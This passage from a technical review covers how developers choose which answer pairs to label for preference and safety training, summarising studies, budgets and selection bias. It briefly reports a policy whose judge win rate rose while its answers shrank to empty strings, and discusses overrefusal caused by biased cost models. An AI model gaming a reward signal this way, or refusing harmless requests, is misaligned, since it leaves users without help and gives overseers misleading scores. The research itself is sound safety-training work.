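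With 256 labels, the film-review model won 82% of comparisons with its starting version under the gap rule and 76% under random selection. By 768 labels, the rule's lead had shrunk to two points, 90% against 88%. With 512 labels, the summary model won 60% of comparisons with human-written summaries under the gap rule and 56% under random selection. The rule made no clear difference over the first 128 labels, because the implicit score did not yet reflect the labeller's preferences. Choosing prompts on which the policy's own answers were most uncertain helped little by itself.

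*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) reported a much larger reduction in the labels needed. For each helpfulness prompt, a small Gemini model generated 100 answers and a selection rule picked two. The best rule, double Thompson sampling, draws two plausible reward models at random and picks the answer each one scores highest. It matched the performance of random pairs with 30,000 labels while using about a tenth as many.

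A rule based on disagreement started well but fell behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it used labels on answers already known to be poor, which did not help find the best one. This might be less wasteful in safety training, where a cost model has to score how harmful bad answers are. Much of the uncertainty was noise, because the labels came from a simulated rater, built on a larger Gemini model, that would give the same label twice only 62% of the time on average.

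Das and colleagues (2024) developed a related approach, active preference optimisation. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) explains that the method uses confidence bands around the estimated rewards, takes both answers in a pair into account, and does not require the reward to be a weighted sum of features.

Melo and colleagues used existing human labels for pairs of summaries. On Reddit posts, choosing pairs by plain information gain did no better than choosing them at random. One reason was that the researchers chose many pairs at a time, and pairs with high scores often repeated the same prompts. About 30% of the prompts in a typical batch were duplicates.

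They fixed this by also rewarding prompts unlike those already chosen. The combined rule needed 33% fewer labels than random selection on Reddit posts and 68% fewer on news articles, which were not in the training data. Both figures are based on the probability that the model gave to people's actual choices. This measure penalises confident mistakes, so it is closer to calibration than the win rates in most other experiments.

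### When random selection does as well

Shen and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing which answers to compare, using Anthropic's harmlessness prompts and labels from open reward models. D-optimality and its past-aware version produced the best rankings and varied least between runs, and they worked better in small batches. This is encouraging evidence on safety prompts, but the researchers tested how well one reward model can learn another's rankings. They did not train a policy or measure its safety.

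Asghari and colleagues used disagreement at a larger scale. They drew 16 answers to each prompt and labelled the pair on which 100 small reward networks disagreed most. For a question about the sentiment of a comment, the networks disagreed least about "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and most about "positive" and "Neutral." The same rule might skip two nearly identical refusals. The tenfold saving they reported came from combining this rule with frequent updates to the policy, so selection accounts for only part of it. Their online method also beat the offline one when the online method used random pairs.

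In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found that popular rules for choosing which answers to compare could do worse than choosing at random. They collected answers from 30 open models to about 60,000 general prompts, and a language model judged the chosen pairs. The first column of the table shows how much each set of pairs improved a model trained with DPO, averaged over four benchmarks. The second shows how much it improved a separate reward model. A difference of 0.008 in the first column or 0.02 in the second is large enough to be meaningful.

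| How the researchers chose pairs | Gain for the DPO model | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---:|---:|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Greatest uncertainty about the preference | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Largest plausible gap | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Best against worst, after judging all 30 answers | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| Same large and small model every time | 0.137 | 0.100 |

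Double Thompson sampling, the best rule in the 2024 experiment, did worse than random selection here because it tends to pick two strong answers. In 2024 the reward model was only used to pick the best of 100 answers, but DPO needs a contrast between the two answers it compares. Selecting for the best answers can reproduce the shift that makes later safety rounds difficult, because both answers in each pair are good. Rules that selected pairs with a large gap between the answers avoided this problem, and DPO gave better results with 5,000 to 10,000 of those pairs than with 60,000 random ones.

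However, a large gap is not enough to train a good reward model. Always comparing answers from the same large and small model produced the best DPO result but by far the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor reward model to the lack of variety in the answers. All the answers came from models other than the one being trained, so the results may not carry over to on-policy safety data.

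#### Harmlessness data and DPO

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, using online DPO on Anthropic's harmlessness prompts with three small models. In one version, they labelled random pairs. In the other, they used almost the same rule as Muldrew and colleagues, first choosing prompts on which the policy was uncertain and then pairs with a large implicit gap. Each cell gives the win rates over the starting policy for random pairs and then selected pairs, averaged over three runs.

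| Judge | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-2B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5-mini | 85.5%, 78.5% | 85.1%, 66.4% | 68.5%, 65.1% |
| Skywork | 77.1%, 72.7% | 60.9%, 61.5% | 73.6%, 72.7% |
| Beaver | 86.3%, 87.5% | 60.2%, 60.5% | 54.9%, 75.9% |
| DeBERTa | 73.7%, 96.5% | 97.9%, 96.7% | 78.9%, 97.4% |

With the two strongest judges, random pairs usually did as well as selected pairs or better. Selection took 181 seconds per cycle, compared with 9 for random pairs. But selection seemed to prevent some failures. With Beaver as judge, training on random pairs lowered Gemma's average accuracy on general benchmarks by 9.6 percentage points, with large differences between runs, while selected pairs left it unchanged.

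The win rate could rise while the answers got worse. In one Gemma run, the win rate under Beaver rose above 70% while the policy's answers shrank until all 16 in a sample were empty. An empty answer is harmless, but a pair of them gives a labeller nothing to compare. Oh and colleagues call Beaver a safety-specific judge, but the model they list is the *Safe RLHF* project's reward model, which scores helpfulness, rather than its cost model.

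Oh and colleagues suggest that a policy's own answers are already varied enough for random pairs to work well. That may be true early in training, but their policies started from ordinary supervised training and had not been through several safety rounds. Random selection may be much less efficient when only one pair in 20 is mixed, and nobody seems to have run the same comparison at that stage.

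#### Other limits on the savings

Real labels are a harder test than simulated ones. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) studied control tasks, such as steering a simulated robot hand. In its tests with crowdsourced human preferences, no method beat the version of itself that chose comparisons at random. Melo and colleagues did save human labels, but most of the large savings come from studies with artificial labellers.

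The benefit also depends on the model. *ActiveDPO* (2025) reports that selection methods perform more alike on larger models, and suggests the same is likely on very noisy data. The most useful pairs also differed between models, so pairs chosen for a first-round policy may suit a third-round policy less well. ActiveDPO's selection rule scores pairs by the gradients they produce. Without a correction, it would favour long answers, which tend to produce larger gradients, and a developer could unintentionally build a dataset of long answers.

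*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proves that some methods that favour potentially excellent answers can explore inefficiently. It proposes concentrating on pairs of answers whose uncertain difference in reward could change the policy, such as a refusal and a useful answer to a borderline prompt. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) develops an optimal-design rule with a guarantee on the number of labels, which adapts to the difficulty of the problem.

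### Simpler ways to add contrast

Developers can also change how they produce the answers, without estimating uncertainty at all.

Taking some answers from an old checkpoint quickly increases the share of mixed pairs, in which one answer is safe and the other unsafe. If one answer in each pair came from the original Alpaca-7B and the other from the final *Safe RLHF* policy, about 53% of pairs would be mixed, assuming independence, compared with 4.8% if both came from the final policy. But only half the answers would be on-policy, and Alpaca would have written the unsafe answer in 98% of the mixed pairs. A reward model could fit those labels by detecting Alpaca's style, much as *More is Less* found with answers from GPT-4o. Using several checkpoints, and including safe answers from the old ones, would make style a less reliable cue.

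Raising the temperature draws more varied answers from the current policy, including some just outside its usual range. If the policy has a 99% chance of starting with a refusal and a 1% chance of starting to comply, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the chance of starting to comply to 9%. But it also makes the rest of the answer more random, so labellers may have to judge garbled text that users would almost never see.

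Sampling more answers keeps every candidate on-policy. If 2.45% of answers are unsafe and independent of one another, 16 samples will include at least one unsafe answer for 33% of prompts. The true share would be lower because failures cluster on certain prompts. Labelling only the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers reduces the cost, but harmful answers with middling scores then go unlabelled. If the scoring model badly overrates a harmful answer, that answer may be selected as the highest-scoring one, and a labeller can correct the mistake.

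Developers can also compare answers to different prompts. In the first round of *Safe RLHF*, pairing answers at random across all the prompts would have raised the share of mixed pairs from 15% to about 50%, while keeping every answer on-policy. Shen and colleagues found that such comparisons made every rule they tested more efficient. But labellers must then compare answers to unrelated questions, and the reward model may learn differences between the prompts.

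To target overrefusal, developers can match each harmful prompt with a harmless one that looks similar. For example, one user asks how to close their mother's bank account without her knowing, and another asks how to close their mother's account under a power of attorney. Labelers should prefer a refusal for the first prompt and a direct answer for the second, so a reward model that always favours refusals will get one of them wrong. The answers can all be on-policy, but the prompts will no longer reflect what users usually ask. If the policy refuses both prompts almost every time, developers will also need to get a direct answer another way, such as by sampling from an older checkpoint or giving the policy extra instructions.

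### A labelling budget

Suppose a developer wants 1,000 mixed pairs from a policy that produces them 4.8% of the time. With random labelling, that takes about 21,000 labels. If failures cluster on certain prompts and the true share of mixed pairs is half as large, it takes twice as many.

A cheap classifier can reduce the number of labels by flagging pairs that look mixed. Assume it flags 80% of mixed pairs (its recall) and that half of the pairs it flags really are mixed (its precision). The developer then has to sample more pairs but label far fewer:

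| | Random labelling | Label flagged pairs | Flagged pairs plus 1,000 random rejects |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Pairs sampled | 20,800 | 26,000 | 26,000 |
| Pairs labelled | 20,800 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Mixed pairs found | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| Mixed pairs sampled but missed | 0 | 250 | 240 |

The classifier cuts the number of labels by about 90%, but that reduction shrinks as the policy improves. If mixed pairs fell to 2% and the classifier still flagged the same fraction of each kind, precision would drop to about 29%, and the developer would need to sample 62,500 pairs and label about 3,500 of them.

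Recall can also differ between policies, and a test by Deng and colleagues gives some idea of how much. They built a small classifier from a policy's internal states and used it to choose the best of several answers. The average share marked unsafe fell from 41.1% to 25.1% for Llama 2 7B, but only from 38.4% to 36.3% for the 13B version. A developer therefore has to check a classifier again on each new policy.

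The 250 missed pairs are the main danger because they may have something in common. Suppose a fifth of the mixed pairs contain dangerous medical advice in a reassuring tone, and the classifier misses all of them. Random labelling would have included about 200 of these pairs. Screening would include none, even with ten times as many sampled pairs. Retraining the classifier on the flagged pairs would not help, because the pairs it misses never reach a labeller.

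Labelling 1,000 random rejects would turn up about ten of the missed pairs and still keep the total cost to a seventh of the budget for random sampling. Ten examples may be enough for developers to notice the pattern and search for more. Labellers still have to recognise the harm, so developers may need to send rejects that involve medical advice to clinicians.

### How selection can move the line between safe and unsafe

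Discarding pairs after labelling changes the chance that a given answer is marked unsafe, whereas screening answers by their text does not. For example, if a developer labels random pairs and trains a cost model only on those with one safe and one unsafe answer, half of the training answers are unsafe, compared with 2.45% of the policy's ordinary output.

If the two answers in each pair are independent, an unsafe answer stays in the data 97.55% of the time and a safe one only 2.45% of the time. This makes the odds that an answer is unsafe look about 40 times too high, which adds 3.7 points to its cost. An answer with a 5% chance of an unsafe label should have a cost of about −3, but the cost model would give it +0.7 and classify it as unsafe. Trying to restore contrast could therefore cause the overrefusal that the developer hoped to prevent.

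One remedy is to have the cost model learn the ranking from the mixed pairs and the zero point from a random sample of answers. The loss that Dai and colleagues used for their cost model already has a separate term for each.

### Why selected pairs make a poor test set

Tests need random pairs as well, because overall accuracy depends on the mix of pairs. A reward model with Llama 2's accuracies would score about 76% on a test set that was half mixed and half safe-safe pairs, but 59% on the policy's ordinary pairs. Choosing test pairs by predictive uncertainty would instead understate accuracy, because most of the pairs would be close calls. Selected pairs also misrepresent the policy, since half of the flagged pairs in the budget are mixed, about ten times their share of the policy's ordinary pairs.

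The simplest solution is to set aside a random sample of pairs before any selection and never train on it. A sample of 2,000 would contain about 96 mixed pairs, enough to measure an accuracy of 94% on them with a standard error of 2.4 percentage points.

A developer can also correct a selected sample by giving more weight to the pairs that were less likely to reach a labeller:

$$\hat L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in S} \frac{\ell_i}{s_i}$$

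Here $N$ is the number of pairs sampled, $S$ is the set of labelled pairs, $s_i$ is the chance that the developer labels pair $i$, and $\ell_i$ is the value being averaged, such as 1 for a mixed pair and 0 for any other. In the budget, the developer labels every flagged pair and one in 24 of the rejects. The ten mixed pairs found among the rejects therefore count as 240, which brings the estimated total to 1,240, close to the true 1,250. With only ten examples, the estimate for the rejects could easily be off by a third.

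Like the other reweighting methods, this correction cannot make up for what is missing from the data, so it fails if a developer labels only the highest-scoring pairs. Each round also needs a new random slice, because the old one contains an earlier policy's answers.
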